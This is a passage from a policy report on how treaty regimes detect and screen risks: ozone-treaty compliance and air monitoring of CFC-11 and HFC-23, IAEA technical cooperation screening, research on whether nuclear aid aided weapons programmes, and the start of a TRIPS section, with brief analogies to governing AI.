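| 2023 | 0 | 24.77 | 33.20 | 57.76 |
| 2024 | 17.9 | 21.61 | 50.7 | 51.43 |

North Korea's overshoot was trivial in 2021 but not in 2023. The committee seems to have lost patience because it repeatedly asked North Korea for explanations and a revised plan and got neither. The annual meetings had also cautioned North Korea three times.

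The members then suspended all HCFC trade between North Korea and the rest of the membership until it returns to compliance or they decide otherwise. They made the decision without any real discussion and with no North Korean delegate present. IISD reported that one delegate called the suspension a "clear escalation" from the treaty's usual approach.

Consumption means production plus imports minus exports, so in 2024 North Korea must have imported about 30 tonnes net, or 58 percent of its consumption. If the suspension ended those imports and nobody smuggled, consumption would fall to about 22 tonnes, well below the promised 50.7. Production would still be over its limit, and a trade suspension can't stop factories from selling at home. The committee also relied on North Korea's own figures, and would have had little evidence of a violation if the country had reported meeting its targets.

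### CFC-11 in the air

The figures for CFC-11 turned out to be wrong. Factories had used it to make insulating foam, and members had agreed to end its production worldwide by 2010. Old foam and refrigerators still leak it, so scientists expected emissions to decline slowly.

Stations in remote places measure how much CFC-11 is in the air. The gas lasts for about fifty years, so roughly a fiftieth of the total breaks down each year, and scientists can work out emissions without relying on countries' reports. In rounded numbers, the atmosphere held about 5 million tonnes in 2012, and 100,000 tonnes broke down in a year. If the total fell by 45,000 tonnes, 55,000 tonnes must have been emitted. If it later fell by only 30,000 tonnes a year, emissions must have risen to about 70,000.

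Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported in *Nature* in May 2018 that the atmospheric concentration of CFC-11 had been falling about half as fast since 2012. They estimated that annual emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes, or 25 percent, although governments had reported almost no production since 2006. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also widened, which pointed to a source in the north.

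Identifying the country responsible required measurements from closer to the source. In May 2019, Matthew Rigby, Sunyoung Park and colleagues, also writing in *Nature*, used data from stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma. These stations record short spikes when the wind brings polluted air, and a weather model can trace each spike back to a region. Eastern China's emissions were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, an increase equal to 40 to 60 percent of the global rise. Most of it came from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had already found foam companies in several Chinese provinces that said they used CFC-11.

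Chinese authorities inspected foam makers and closed illegal production sites. Global emissions then fell by 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to about 52,000 tonnes, which was close to the 2008–2012 average. Eastern China's emissions returned to their earlier level. The members never found China in non-compliance, and publicity and Chinese law enforcement seem to have brought emissions down.

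National reports missed the gas because governments can report only what they know or choose to disclose, and illegal factories don't report their production. Air sampling can detect emissions that go unreported, and South Korea can sample air blowing from China without China's permission. But sampling is slower and less exact. Scientists discovered the rise in emissions about five years after it began, and they had to infer new production from those emissions, which is difficult because some of the gas stays in foam for decades. Where no station is downwind, they may detect a global excess without being able to locate its source. Monitoring AI is a more basic problem, because a misused model leaves no trace in the air for another country to sample.

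### The HFC-23 gap

The members have had less success with HFC-23, a by-product of HCFC manufacture. For about twenty years, emissions calculated from air measurements matched those expected from reports to within 700 tonnes a year on average. A larger gap appeared in 2015 and has not closed, according to *Response to Decision XXXVI/3* (Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues, 2025).

TEAP's *Response to Decision XXXVII/2* (2026) puts HFC-23 emissions at about 14,000 tonnes a year in 2022–2024, down from a peak of 17,000 in 2018 and 2019. Known sources account for 1,500 to 3,500 tonnes. The gap between estimated emissions and known sources was 9,600 to 13,300 tonnes in 2023. That is equivalent to 142–197 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, since a tonne of HFC-23 warms the climate as much as 14,800 tonnes of carbon dioxide over a century.

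Eastern China again accounts for a large part. Montzka and colleagues used the Jeju measurements to estimate that the region emitted 5,600 tonnes in 2023, while China reported 900 tonnes for the whole country. A Chinese vice-minister said in September 2026 that the country had destroyed 17,000 tonnes a year over the past five years (张, 2026, *La Chine dépasse ses objectifs de réduction des gaz à effet de serre*). China reported generating about 19,200 tonnes in 2023. If that figure is right and factories making HCFCs released all 5,600 tonnes, they can't have destroyed more than 13,600 tonnes that year. Alternatively, the factories may have generated more than China reported, or other industries may be responsible for the emissions. The air measurements can't show which explanation is right.

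Outside China, emissions from north-western Europe were also several times higher than reported, though the amounts were small. Regional estimates cover only about 43 percent of the world's HFC-23 emissions, and there are none since 2019 for India, Russia, Mexico, Argentina or the United States, all of which report generating the gas.

The date may suggest a cause, because factories lost income in 2015 when the market in carbon credits for destroying HFC-23 ended. TEAP experts pointed out the coincidence to delegates in November 2025 but called any link speculative. If the two are linked, some plants kept their equipment but stopped running it when the payments ended.

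At the same meeting, one delegation wanted more detail from the scientists on eastern China. Others objected to naming a region, and the members removed the mention of eastern China. China's delegates said they were working with researchers to find the sources, and asked why other countries were not investigating at home and why the United States was delaying its own data. A year later in Kigali, the members settled on encouraging countries to share measurements voluntarily.

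The treaty's members have done more about the missing stations. In July 2026 the fund's Executive Committee set aside $9.25 million for three pilot projects in regional monitoring and brought in the World Meteorological Organization to help run them, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Landmark decisions define the 98th meeting of the Executive Committee* (2026). It approved another $1.8 million to keep three existing stations running. These sums are small beside the hundreds of millions the fund spends on phasing the chemicals out. Unlike the host of a refrigerator factory, the host of a station may be paying staff to collect evidence against itself or its neighbours. In Kigali that November the members discussed further stations, mainly in the global South. They considered financing, data-sharing and liability, but could not agree on the terms for host countries and adopted no decision.

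## How the IAEA grants and screens technical cooperation

The officials who run the IAEA's technical cooperation (TC) programme judge whether each requested project will work and whether it could help a weapons programme. They have to consider weapons because staff who learn to handle medical isotopes gain some of the skills they would need to handle material for a bomb. The ozone fund, by contrast, can pay for a new production line without considering what else a factory might do with it. For most of TC's history, officials checked whether projects would work much more thoroughly than whether they could help a weapons programme.

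### One project through the system

The IAEA plans its projects in two-year cycles. For 2024–2025, its Board of Governors approved five national projects for Uzbekistan, according to Kun.uz's *IAEA Board of Governors approved five national projects of Uzbekistan*. One is meant to make the country's research reactor safer and more useful. Research reactors produce neutrons for experiments and isotopes for medicine instead of electricity, but some can also produce plutonium.

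A technical cooperation project begins in the recipient country, more than a year before any money is disbursed. Each government names a national liaison officer, who gathers proposals from hospitals, universities and ministries. In November 2024, over 160 of these officers from 122 countries met in Vienna to design projects for the next cycle (IAEA, *Director General Opens National Liaison Office Meeting*, 2024). Many governments also write a framework that sets their priorities for several years. Nigeria's atomic energy commission, which is also the country's liaison office, drew up the 2024–2029 framework with other national bodies (Ahmed, *Energy from Atom as Pathway to Economic and Technological Development of Nigeria*, 2024).

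The proposal must include a work plan, a timetable and the help requested. The government must also explain why nuclear technology is the best way to reach the goal and state whether it has the safety and security arrangements to carry out the work. IAEA staff send comments, and the two sides usually go through several rounds of revision, according to Getmansky's *Who Gets What from IOs*. The staff favour projects that fit national plans, have strong government support and seem likely to succeed.

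The agency's safeguards department, which runs the inspections, then reviews proposals for proliferation risk. Its staff know what nuclear material a country has declared and which of their questions it has not answered. For a research reactor, they would ask whether the new equipment could help someone separate plutonium and whether the agency already inspects the site. Their concerns can change or stop a project, although no formal rule makes aid depend on a country's non-proliferation record.

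The Board makes the final decision. Some of its 35 members are chosen because they are advanced in nuclear technology, and the rest are elected for two years. A committee of the Board discusses the programme each November, and the Board then approves it, in practice by consensus. Because the Board considers hundreds of projects together, a government that objects to one at the meeting risks delaying help for everyone else, so it is easier to raise objections with the staff beforehand.

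Before delivery, the recipient normally signs an agreement that covers peaceful use, safety standards, physical protection and, where needed, IAEA safeguards. The peaceful-use promise comes from Article XI of the agency's Statute, which bars recipients from using the help "in such a way as to further any military purpose". Getmansky found that some countries received help without signing the standard agreement, though signing made receiving help much more likely. Recipients other than the least developed countries also pay 5 percent of the cost of their national projects, at least half of it in advance.

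The IAEA then buys equipment, sends experts and pays for training abroad. In 2024 it spent €772,399 on national projects in Uzbekistan, €637,376 of it on procurement, according to the IAEA's *Technical Cooperation Report for 2024* (2025). Uzbekistan paid its full €24,960 share of the programme's main fund that year.

Even an approved project can stall if the supplier's government refuses an export licence or a visa. The G-77 and China (2026), the main bloc of developing countries, complained to the Board that such delays and denials were arbitrary. Export and visa controls let individual supplier governments screen the aid a second time, on criteria that the IAEA does not control.

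The recipient takes ownership of the equipment and reports on progress. Donors still want better evidence of results. In June 2026, the EU's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)* (2026) noted the agency's efforts to improve evaluation with "verifiable and transparent indicators". It is fairly easy to check whether a reactor runs better, but harder to track what a trained chemist does ten years later.

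### What the rules allow

Article III of the Statute authorises the IAEA to supply materials, services, equipment and facilities, "with due consideration for the needs of the under-developed areas of the world". The same article forbids it to attach political, economic, military or other conditions that are incompatible with the Statute. Much of the later argument has been about which conditions are incompatible. The Statute itself provides for a promise of peaceful use and related inspections, so these are clearly allowed. It is much less clear whether the IAEA may require a country to sign a further treaty.

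The IAEA's Board of Governors set the rules for technical cooperation in 1979, in INFCIRC/267. The agency helps only governments that ask, gives priority to developing countries and supports only peaceful uses, which the rules define to exclude any nuclear explosive device. That definition closed a loophole, since India had called its 1974 nuclear test a peaceful explosion. Recipients must also meet safety and physical protection standards, and projects in sensitive areas come under IAEA safeguards.

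The agency set its strictest limit in 1977, when it refused to supply technology for enrichment and reprocessing. Enrichment raises the proportion of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and reprocessing separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. Both are steps in the nuclear fuel cycle that can also produce material for a bomb.

A ban on a whole category is easy to apply because nobody has to judge the applicant's intentions. But staff still have to judge, one by one, requests outside it that could be misused. For example, a project to extract isotopes for hospitals may need hot cells, which are shielded boxes with remote-controlled arms, and a country could use similar cells to separate small amounts of plutonium.

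### Where the money goes and where it comes from

The IAEA's technical cooperation programme is small and focuses mostly on medicine and agriculture. In 2024 it supported 151 countries and territories, 36 of them among the least developed, according to the IAEA. It spent €137.3 million, a little over half of it on procurement and the rest on people.

| Field, 2024 | Spending (€ million) | Share |
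|---|---|---|
| Health and nutrition | 41.6 | 30.3% |
| Food and agriculture | 28.2 | 20.5% |
| Nuclear knowledge | 22.6 | 16.5% |
| Safety and security | 20.6 | 15.0% |
| Water and environment | 9.7 | 7.1% |
| Industrial uses and radiation technology | 7.4 | 5.4% |
| Energy | 7.3 | 5.3% |

In 2010 the IAEA spent $114 million on 890 active projects, and less than 6 percent of that went to the fuel cycle. Budget share is a poor measure of risk, though, because training a few specialists costs very little.

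Two-thirds of the technical cooperation money received in 2024 was members' voluntary payments to the Technical Cooperation Fund. The Statute separates the cost of the help the agency gives from its administrative costs, which include inspections and must be shared by all members. Compulsory dues brought in €423.3 million in 2024, according to the IAEA. Many rich countries see technical cooperation as what they give developing countries in return for accepting the agency's work on inspections and security, while developing countries see it as development aid. Keeping the fund voluntary also protects donors, because developing countries have a majority in the General Conference, where all members vote, and compulsory funding would give that majority more influence over what donors pay.

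The payments are less voluntary than they sound. Members set a yearly target and divide it among themselves according to the UN scale of assessments. The 2024 target was €96 million, of which the United States was due to pay 25 percent and China 14.7 percent. Members paid 95 percent of the total. The agency also gives less to countries that do not pay their share. Getmansky's estimates suggest that a recipient that paid in full got about 16 percent more the next year than a similar one that paid nothing.

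Of 177 members in 2024, 111 paid in full, 16 paid part and 50 paid nothing. Most of the 50 owed very little. Spain, which had paid none of its €1.97 million by the end of the year, accounted for about two-fifths of the unpaid total. Chile also paid nothing, and received €1.6 million in help, including its share of regional projects.

The G-77 and China reported that members paid 99.6 percent of the target in 2025, although the Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna put the figure at 96.6 percent. Either would be an improvement, but the group mainly complained that total new resources had fallen while more countries needed help. The longer record partly supports this complaint, since the target rose by 14 percent between 2016 and 2024, less than prices in the euro area.

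Donors have filled some of the gap with extra contributions for purposes they choose. These grew from 15 percent of the programme's resources in 2015 to 25 percent in 2024. When the Board approves a project that the fund has no money for, the project waits on a list until a donor picks it. Recipients dislike this because it shifts the choice from the Board to donors. The United States gave nearly a third of these contributions between 2011 and 2017, according to *Nuclear Technical Cooperation* (Ford 2018), a speech by the American assistant secretary of state for non-proliferation.

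### Screening by title

The IAEA's own reviews of proliferation risk were weak before 2005, when it made checks by its safeguards department a more regular step. The United States ran a separate review, in which the Department of Energy asked experts at national laboratories to check proposed projects for anything that might help a weapons programme, so that American diplomats could object before the Board voted.

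In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined how well this had worked. The experts had reviewed 1,565 proposals between 1998 and 2006, but for 97 percent of them the IAEA had supplied only a title. That left about 46 that the experts could assess in any detail.

A project titled "Upgrading the research reactor" could involve new fire alarms or a way to irradiate uranium. An expert who saw only the title could either let the project through or object to it along with many harmless ones. The audit covered only what the Americans saw, and IAEA staff had the full proposals. But the programme's largest donor had too little information to catch what the agency missed. Any body that screened requests for help with AI would also need full proposals, which applicants may have good reasons to keep private.

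The auditors also objected to some of the recipients. Cuba, Iran, Sudan and Syria, which the United States then listed as sponsors of terrorism, had received more than $55 million between 1997 and 2007. American law barred much direct aid to these countries, but American contributions helped pay for the programme. This is hard to avoid in a common fund whose rules forbid political conditions, because a donor would undermine the rule by keeping its money from particular members.

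### A right or a privilege

The G-77 and China told the Board in June 2026 that promoting and transferring nuclear technology is the agency's main statutory function. They argued that aid should carry no conditions, that nuclear security should not be a requirement for a project, and that the screening guidelines in INFCIRC/267 are already "sufficient and effective". Their position draws on Article IV of the NPT, which recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. These countries believe they are owed the help because they gave up nuclear weapons.

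In his speech, Ford argued instead that the United States and other suppliers can share nuclear technology only because inspections and export controls give them confidence that nobody will misuse it. On this view, a country that weakens those controls also weakens its own claim to assistance.

Neither position settles what to do about a particular request. A right to pursue peaceful nuclear energy does not oblige the IAEA to pay for every reactor, and the need for confidence does not justify a cancer clinic losing its equipment because of what its government does elsewhere. The EU called the programme "demand-driven and non-discriminatory", which is closer to the developing countries' language than to Ford's.

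In November 2006 the Board declined Iran's request for safety help with a heavy-water reactor under construction at Arak, a type well suited to making plutonium. The following month the UN Security Council limited the IAEA's technical cooperation with Iran mainly to food, agriculture, medicine, safety and other humanitarian purposes. In March 2007 the Board ended or cut back 22 of the 55 projects involving Iran.

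The cut shows that the Board can withdraw aid, but it had a Security Council resolution to rely on. There was no resolution against Syria in 2008, when it requested help in planning a nuclear power plant. Inspectors were investigating whether a Syrian building that Israel had bombed was a secret reactor, and the United States and some of its allies opposed the request. The agency's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, defended Syria's right to receive help while the allegations remained unproven, and the Board approved the project.

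Aid to Iran continued on a modest scale. In 2024 the agency spent €460,805 on national projects there, though Iran paid nothing into the fund. In June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement (IAEA, 2026). The Statute allows but does not require the Board to suspend assistance after such a finding. In August 2025 Britain, France and Germany began a 30-day process to restore the earlier UN resolutions, including the limits on technical cooperation. The process ended in September, but Russia and China do not accept that those resolutions are back in force.

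### Politics in the allocation

Aid that is formally unconditional may still reward cooperation informally. Getmansky tested this with data on 157 IAEA members from 2004 to 2012. She measured how far each country's voting in the UN General Assembly was from that of the United States, on a scale from 0 (identical positions) to 1 (most distant). She also compared countries that held a seat on the Board, or had accepted the Additional Protocol, with similar countries that had not. The Additional Protocol is a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors wider access, including to places a government has not declared.

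Aid depended on the combination of a country's distance from the United States and its influence, and closeness alone did not bring more. For countries at a distance of 0.75 or more, a Board seat was associated with a chance of receiving aid about 10 percentage points higher. Accepting the Additional Protocol had a similar association for the most distant countries. A country like Cuba, at about 0.9, received an estimated 27 percent more money once the protocol was in force, with a plausible range of 1 to 60 percent. Getmansky estimates that the link between the protocol and larger sums is positive only beyond about 0.7. She concludes that donors use aid to obtain concessions from governments that would not otherwise make them.

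Poorer recipients got larger sums and were more likely to get help with health and farming. Countries in civil wars were less likely to receive any help, perhaps because they could not have used it well.

Her example of the United Arab Emirates shows how hard it is to separate a reward from ordinary demand. The country received less than $100,000 a year before 2009 and $455,700 in 2009, when it signed the Additional Protocol. But it was also preparing to build its first nuclear power plant, which gave it reasons both to ask for more help and to reassure its suppliers. The wide ranges around her estimates also include quite small effects.

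The data are also limited to aid that countries received. The IAEA does not publish the requests it turns down, so a country that never applied looks the same as one the agency refused. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the screening stops many risky projects or hardly any.

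## Whether nuclear aid helped weapons programmes

Outsiders can see which countries received nuclear help, from the IAEA or from individual governments, and which later tried to build a bomb, but not which requests the IAEA refused. Political scientists have compared these records and still disagree about whether the help contributed to weapons programmes, partly because "nuclear help" ranges from a course on radiotherapy to a plant that extracts plutonium. Very few countries have ever tried to build a bomb, so each one also has a large effect on the statistics.

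Aid can reach a weapons programme as resources, know-how or contacts. A government that receives a research reactor or a shielded laboratory saves the money it would have cost, and may also use the facility for weapons work. Know-how is harder to hand over. Matthew Kroenig (2009) explains in *Importing the Bomb* that uranium centrifuges spin at roughly the speed of sound, and that inexperienced engineers often lose control of them. Iraq failed with at least four methods of enrichment between 1981 and 1991 before it settled on another. When China gave Pakistan enrichment technology in the early 1980s, Chinese technicians stayed until the plant worked. Scientists also make contacts abroad through training and joint projects, and these people may later supply parts, advice or a job.

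### Fuel-cycle projects

*Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (Brown and Kaplow, 2014) estimated how a country's chance of starting to pursue nuclear weapons changed with the number and type of the IAEA's own technical cooperation projects it received. It used yearly data for each country from 1972 to 2000, and defined pursuit as taking real steps towards a bomb, not just discussing one. The estimates allowed for other influences such as wealth, industrial capacity and military threats.

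Countries that received more aid projects on the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to start a weapons programme. An increase from 0.7 to 4.1 such projects raised the predicted chance of starting one in any given year from 0.14 to 0.75 percent. Other aid, such as help with medicine and farming, did not raise the risk.

These figures can be checked using the coefficient on fuel-cycle projects, which was 0.504. In this type of model, each extra project multiplies the odds of a start by the same factor, here *e*^0.504, or about 1.7, so 3.4 more projects multiply them by *e*^1.71, or about 5.5. Applied to 0.14 percent, that gives 0.78 percent, which differs slightly from 0.75 because of rounding.

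A yearly chance of 0.75 percent comes to about 7 percent over a decade, compared with 1.4 percent at the lower rate. The same multiplication adds much more to the chance for a country already at risk. For a state like Iran in 2000, Brown and Kaplow estimated that more fuel-cycle aid added 12 percentage points to the yearly chance. If the increase in aid was also 3.4 projects, the odds imply a rise from about 3 percent to about 15 percent.

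The estimate rests on about ten programme starts. A common rule of thumb is to have ten events per variable in such a model, and here there are about ten for all the variables together. The direction of the estimate may well be right, but the difference between, say, a fivefold and a twofold increase deserves little weight.

Countries also choose their projects. A government that is already thinking about a bomb is more likely to want help with uranium than with crop irradiation. In that case the ambition would explain both the projects and the weapons programme, and refusing the projects might not have stopped the programme. The finding on other kinds of aid suggests that future weapons-seekers didn't simply ask for more of everything, but the same pattern would appear if they had picked their projects carefully.

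Brown and Kaplow's lagged models measure aid in earlier years than the outcome. This excludes cases in which a government started a weapons programme and then asked for fuel-cycle help to support it, but not cases in which a government wanted the option of a bomb for ten years before it did anything that researchers would record as a start.

The IAEA's rules are another reason to suspect that intent explains some of the link. The agency's 1977 ban on supplying enrichment and reprocessing technology means its later fuel-cycle projects must have covered less sensitive steps, such as finding uranium or making fuel. Training in those steps could still give a country chemists and engineers who are useful elsewhere, but it is hard to believe that a few such projects alone made a weapons programme five times as likely.

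### Civilian agreements and sensitive transfers

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, examined more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries receiving this help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to succeed, especially if they also faced security threats. He found a higher risk even from help that most people would consider harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research or power reactor. The usual explanation is that a civilian programme lowers the expected cost of a bomb, which makes one more tempting to a government that feels threatened by a neighbour.

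However, a signed agreement is a poor measure of what a country received. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), the political scientist Nicholas Miller pointed out that 24 countries in Fuhrmann's data, including Luxembourg and New Zealand, signed nuclear power agreements but had not started building a power reactor by 2003.

In *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, Fuhrmann himself found that suppliers gave civilian help mainly for strategic reasons, such as strengthening their ties with friendly countries, and that concern about proliferation explained very little. A hostile neighbour may therefore be why a country both attracts more agreements and wants a bomb. Fuhrmann's argument was controversial from the start, and Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) responded to it with *Correspondence* in the same journal.

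Kroenig's own claim is narrower, because he studied only sensitive assistance, meaning the transfer of weapons-usable material, bomb designs, or technology for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium. Of the nine countries that acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2000, three (Israel, China and Pakistan) received this kind of help. In a statistical analysis of all countries, including those that never sought a bomb, he found that recipients were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons, as were countries above a certain level of industrial development.

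| Recipient | Supplier and years | What it supplied | First weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | France, 1958–1965 | A plutonium-producing reactor, a reprocessing plant, a bomb design, training | 1967 |
| China | Soviet Union, 1958–1960 | Key parts for enrichment and reprocessing plants, training | 1964 (test) |
| Pakistan | China, 1981–1986 | Highly enriched uranium, enrichment technology, a bomb design | 1990 |

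The case histories are better evidence here than the regression, because the donated equipment can be traced. In 1958 Israel had an atomic energy commission and one small research reactor. Within ten years it had a bomb. France had built both the reactor that made the plutonium and the plant that separated it. Egypt asked the Soviet Union and China for similar help in the 1960s, but both refused, and Egypt never got beyond a rudimentary civilian programme.

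Sensitive help was neither necessary nor sufficient for building weapons, though. Six of the nine countries built theirs without it. Libya received technology from Pakistan through the network run by the scientist A. Q. Khan, and later agreed to give up its programme. There is also a selection problem. Kroenig found in related work that suppliers tend to give sensitive help to states that share an enemy with them, and these may be the states that would have tried hardest anyway. Still, it would be odd if getting a finished plant, rather than having to design one, made no difference to a determined government.

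### Power reactors and outside pressure

Miller asked whether countries that generate nuclear electricity, or are building reactors to do so, are more likely to seek or get nuclear weapons, a question the other studies had mostly skipped. He used data for 1954–2000 on when countries began to pursue weapons, defined as taking a step such as making a cabinet-level decision or developing technology that has no use except in weapons.

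| | No nuclear energy programme | Nuclear energy programme |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of starting to pursue weapons | 0.20% | 0.51% |
| The same, counting only reactors in operation | 0.25% | 0.17% |
| Weapons programmes that succeeded, since 1954 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 9 |
| US assessments that underestimated the weapons programme | 51.5% | 14.8% |
| US assessments that overestimated it | 15.2% | 48.1% |
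| Years of weapons pursuit in which the US imposed sanctions | 8.9% | 29% |

The first two rows point in opposite directions, again because there are so few cases. Miller's percentages imply 15 weapons programme starts in all, and only one, Argentina's, came in a country with a reactor already running. At the same rate as other countries, those with running reactors would have had 1.5 starts, so their lower rate means almost nothing. Counting reactors under construction raises the number to four, compared with 1.6 at the rate for other countries.

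Richer and more industrial countries are more likely to have reactors, so Miller controlled for wealth and industrial capacity. With these controls, countries with energy programmes had about 1.4 times the odds of pursuing nuclear weapons that other countries had, while industrial capacity multiplied the odds by more than seven. Across his nine main models, the estimated effect of an energy programme was negative in seven and statistically indistinguishable from zero in all nine. The one estimate that came close to statistical significance, from a model without economic controls, became much weaker when he removed Iran, which had stopped work on its power reactor by the time its weapons programme began.

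Miller admits that his tests have little statistical power. They are good evidence against a large effect of energy programmes, but they can't exclude a modest one. The comparison of success rates is even less reliable. He counted North Korea as having no energy programme, since the power reactors that a US-led group began building there in 2002 never got far. Counting it as having one would change the rates to 2 of 7 and 5 of 10.

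The order of events is more persuasive. Ten countries had an energy programme at some point while pursuing weapons, and only five of them had begun the energy programme before they began pursuing weapons. Another 28 countries had energy programmes by 2009 and had never pursued weapons.

Miller's explanation is political. A power programme gives a country skills and equipment, but it also attracts attention, because it involves foreign suppliers, inspectors and large buildings that satellites can photograph. He tested this with 60 declassified US intelligence assessments of 15 countries pursuing weapons. Analysts underestimated the weapons programme about half the time when the country had no energy programme, but only about one time in seven when it had one.

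However, the assessments were not much more accurate when a country had an energy programme. The same data imply that they were right in 37 percent of cases with a programme and 33 percent without. The main change was that there were fewer underestimates and more overestimates. An overestimate can still hold a country back by bringing outside pressure sooner, but it could also bring pressure on a country that has done little. Declassified files may also not be typical of all assessments.

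Governments that most wanted secrecy may have avoided power reactors for that reason, so the reactors may not have caused all of the difference in visibility in the intelligence data. Iraq shows how well a secret programme could avoid detection. After Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq acquired enrichment technology largely without other countries knowing. In 1983 the CIA reported that it could identify no weapons programme there, and thought that getting a bomb by the 1990s would depend on a foreign supplier providing a large reactor.

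A country with an energy programme also risks losing its fuel supply if it seeks weapons. Most power reactors run on enriched uranium, and when Miller wrote, 31 countries had working power programmes but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. In 1977, Taiwanese officials met to discuss American demands over the island's nuclear work. Most argued that Taiwan had to accept them because nuclear plants would soon supply half of its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. Taiwan and South Korea both gave up their weapons programmes in the late 1970s, but Washington was also threatening to withdraw military protection and aid, so fuel was only one of several pressures.

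Sweden came to depend on American nuclear supplies by accident. Its government set up a nuclear energy programme in the late 1940s partly to prepare for making weapons. By the early 1960s its reactors used American heavy water, and its engineers had concluded that switching to reactors fuelled by American enriched uranium would be cheaper. The United States supplied both on condition that they be used peacefully, and a separate route to plutonium would have cost more than such a small programme could justify. Sweden considered building a bomb but never pursued one.

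The four countries that got weapons while they had energy programmes are France, South Africa, India and Pakistan. The United States did not threaten France with sanctions. It sanctioned India and Pakistan in the late 1970s but later waived the penalties for other strategic reasons. South African leaders believed the sanctions against them would continue because of apartheid even if they stopped their weapons work. In all four cases, the threat of losing nuclear trade was either missing or not worth responding to. This fits Miller's argument, but it also means a civilian programme keeps a country from building weapons only as long as suppliers are willing to cut off its nuclear trade.

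Miller limits his conclusion to energy programmes. He accepts that IAEA aid and cooperation agreements may increase the risk of proliferation, and suggests that outsiders watch them less closely than energy programmes and that losing them does a country less harm. If so, his results and Brown and Kaplow's are compatible. A few fuel-cycle projects can teach skills useful for a weapons programme, but losing them does not threaten a country's electricity supply.

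### The scientists who left Yugoslavia

Aid can also weaken a weapons effort from inside. Hymans (2011), in *Proliferation Implications of Civil Nuclear Cooperation*, studied Yugoslavia under Josip Broz Tito, using archives and interviews with the scientists. He chose Yugoslavia as a hard test of his argument because both sides in the Cold War had given it generous nuclear aid with few conditions.

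The Soviet Union agreed in 1956 to build Yugoslavia a research reactor near Belgrade and helped with a smaller training reactor. The United States offered another reactor in 1960, along with $150,000 worth of equipment for a laboratory to extract plutonium. Norwegian engineers then taught the Yugoslavs how to extract it, and in 1966 the Yugoslavs separated their first small quantities. A 1964 American estimate had listed Yugoslavia among eleven countries that could already make nuclear weapons or would soon be able to.

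Tito ordered a bomb at a meeting in 1974, a few weeks after India's first nuclear test. The scientists there were astonished. One of them, Ivo Slaus, the acting head of the nuclear institute in Zagreb, thought Tito was either megalomaniacal or bluffing, and left within a month for a research visit to a US Navy laboratory. The project lasted until 1987 but made essentially no progress.

Hymans explains this with an idea from the economist Albert Hirschman, who argued that people who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it, complain, or stay loyal. Training abroad makes leaving easier for a scientist, because foreign laboratories already know the scientist's work. It makes complaining safer, because a government hesitates to punish someone with famous friends. It also makes loyalty a greater sacrifice, because a person who spends ten years on secret weapons research can publish very little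 of it.

He found examples of all three. Some of the best students who went west on fellowships in the 1950s never returned. Ivan Supek, who founded the Zagreb institute, steered it towards theoretical physics to keep it away from weapons work. He deliberately built an international reputation that made him hard to remove, and he kept opposing the government's nuclear plans after he lost the directorship in 1958. Seven men led the three main institutes during the programme's first decade. By 1961 six had resigned and four had emigrated, and the seventh did both in 1964. Dragoslav Popović, who seemed to confirm the worst fears about open training, published sensitive measurements on uranium-235 while working in Norway and then returned home, but in 1961 he became the IAEA's director of safeguards.

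It is hard to say how much aid contributed to the collapse. Hymans names bad organisation and management as the main cause. The government also opened the borders around 1965 and halved the nuclear budget in 1966, so many scientists would have looked for work abroad even without the aid. About 1,400 scientists left between 1968 and 1973, but that figure covers all fields. Most of the 440 people who trained abroad in the 1950s came back, although some returned because they had failed to find a place in the West.

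The Yugoslav case is stronger evidence against the assumption that a country can use whatever it receives. Yugoslavia had reactors, a laboratory and trained staff, but these did not overcome its organisational problems. A French visitor in 1961 found that the Belgrade institute bought the latest equipment without any coherent plan. Hymans doesn't claim that every recipient would have the same problems. India and China have enough scientists to benefit from contacts abroad even if many leave, and India's nuclear programme was well run.

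Some statistical work also suggests that aid can slow a programme down. Hymans reports that Philipp Bleek's models supported neither Kroenig nor Fuhrmann, and that in some of them countries with more civilian help were less likely to get the bomb. Bleek did not believe that aid could have this effect and suspected that he had left out another factor. Alexander Montgomery got a similar result but took it more seriously, arguing that suppliers often fail to pass on practical skill and that many recipients lack the organisation to absorb it.

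### What kind of help, and how visible

The type of help explains much of the disagreement. The evidence that aid helped weapons programmes is strongest for the equipment and designs that Kroenig studied, which take a country most of the way to producing weapons material. The evidence is suggestive for the IAEA's fuel-cycle projects, disputed for reactors and general training, and absent for medicine and farming. A similar split may apply to AI, where some testing skills are useful to almost anyone and others come close to instructions for misuse.

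For people who screen requests, it matters less whether fuel-cycle aid causes weapons programmes or governments already considering weapons ask for it, because in both cases the request is a reason to look harder at the applicant. It is a weak reason to refuse. At Brown and Kaplow's higher rate of 0.75 percent a year, only about one in 133 countries with four such projects would start a weapons programme in a given year. Reviewers need the full proposal to identify that country, and the American reviewers seldom had it.

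Refusing aid also does harm if it leaves outsiders knowing less. A power programme brings inspectors and foreign engineers into a country and makes it dependent on imported fuel, so suppliers can see what is happening and threaten to cut off the fuel. A short training course gives suppliers much less information and leverage, even if it teaches something useful for weapons. On this evidence, small-scale technical help close to the production of weapons material most needs screening beforehand, because the recipient keeps the skill after the project ends and the supplier may never learn how it is used.

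## How the TRIPS flexibilities work and how often they are used

The TRIPS flexibilities let a government authorize production of a drug before its patent expires, or not grant the patent at all. A government that wants nuclear equipment needs a willing supplier, but with medicines the obstacle is often a patent. A factory in India or Brazil, for example, may be able to make a drug but have to wait until the patent expires. The flexibilities have helped make HIV treatment much cheaper, mostly through routine purchases that got little publicity. The part that WTO members designed for countries without drug factories has hardly worked.

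### What TRIPS requires

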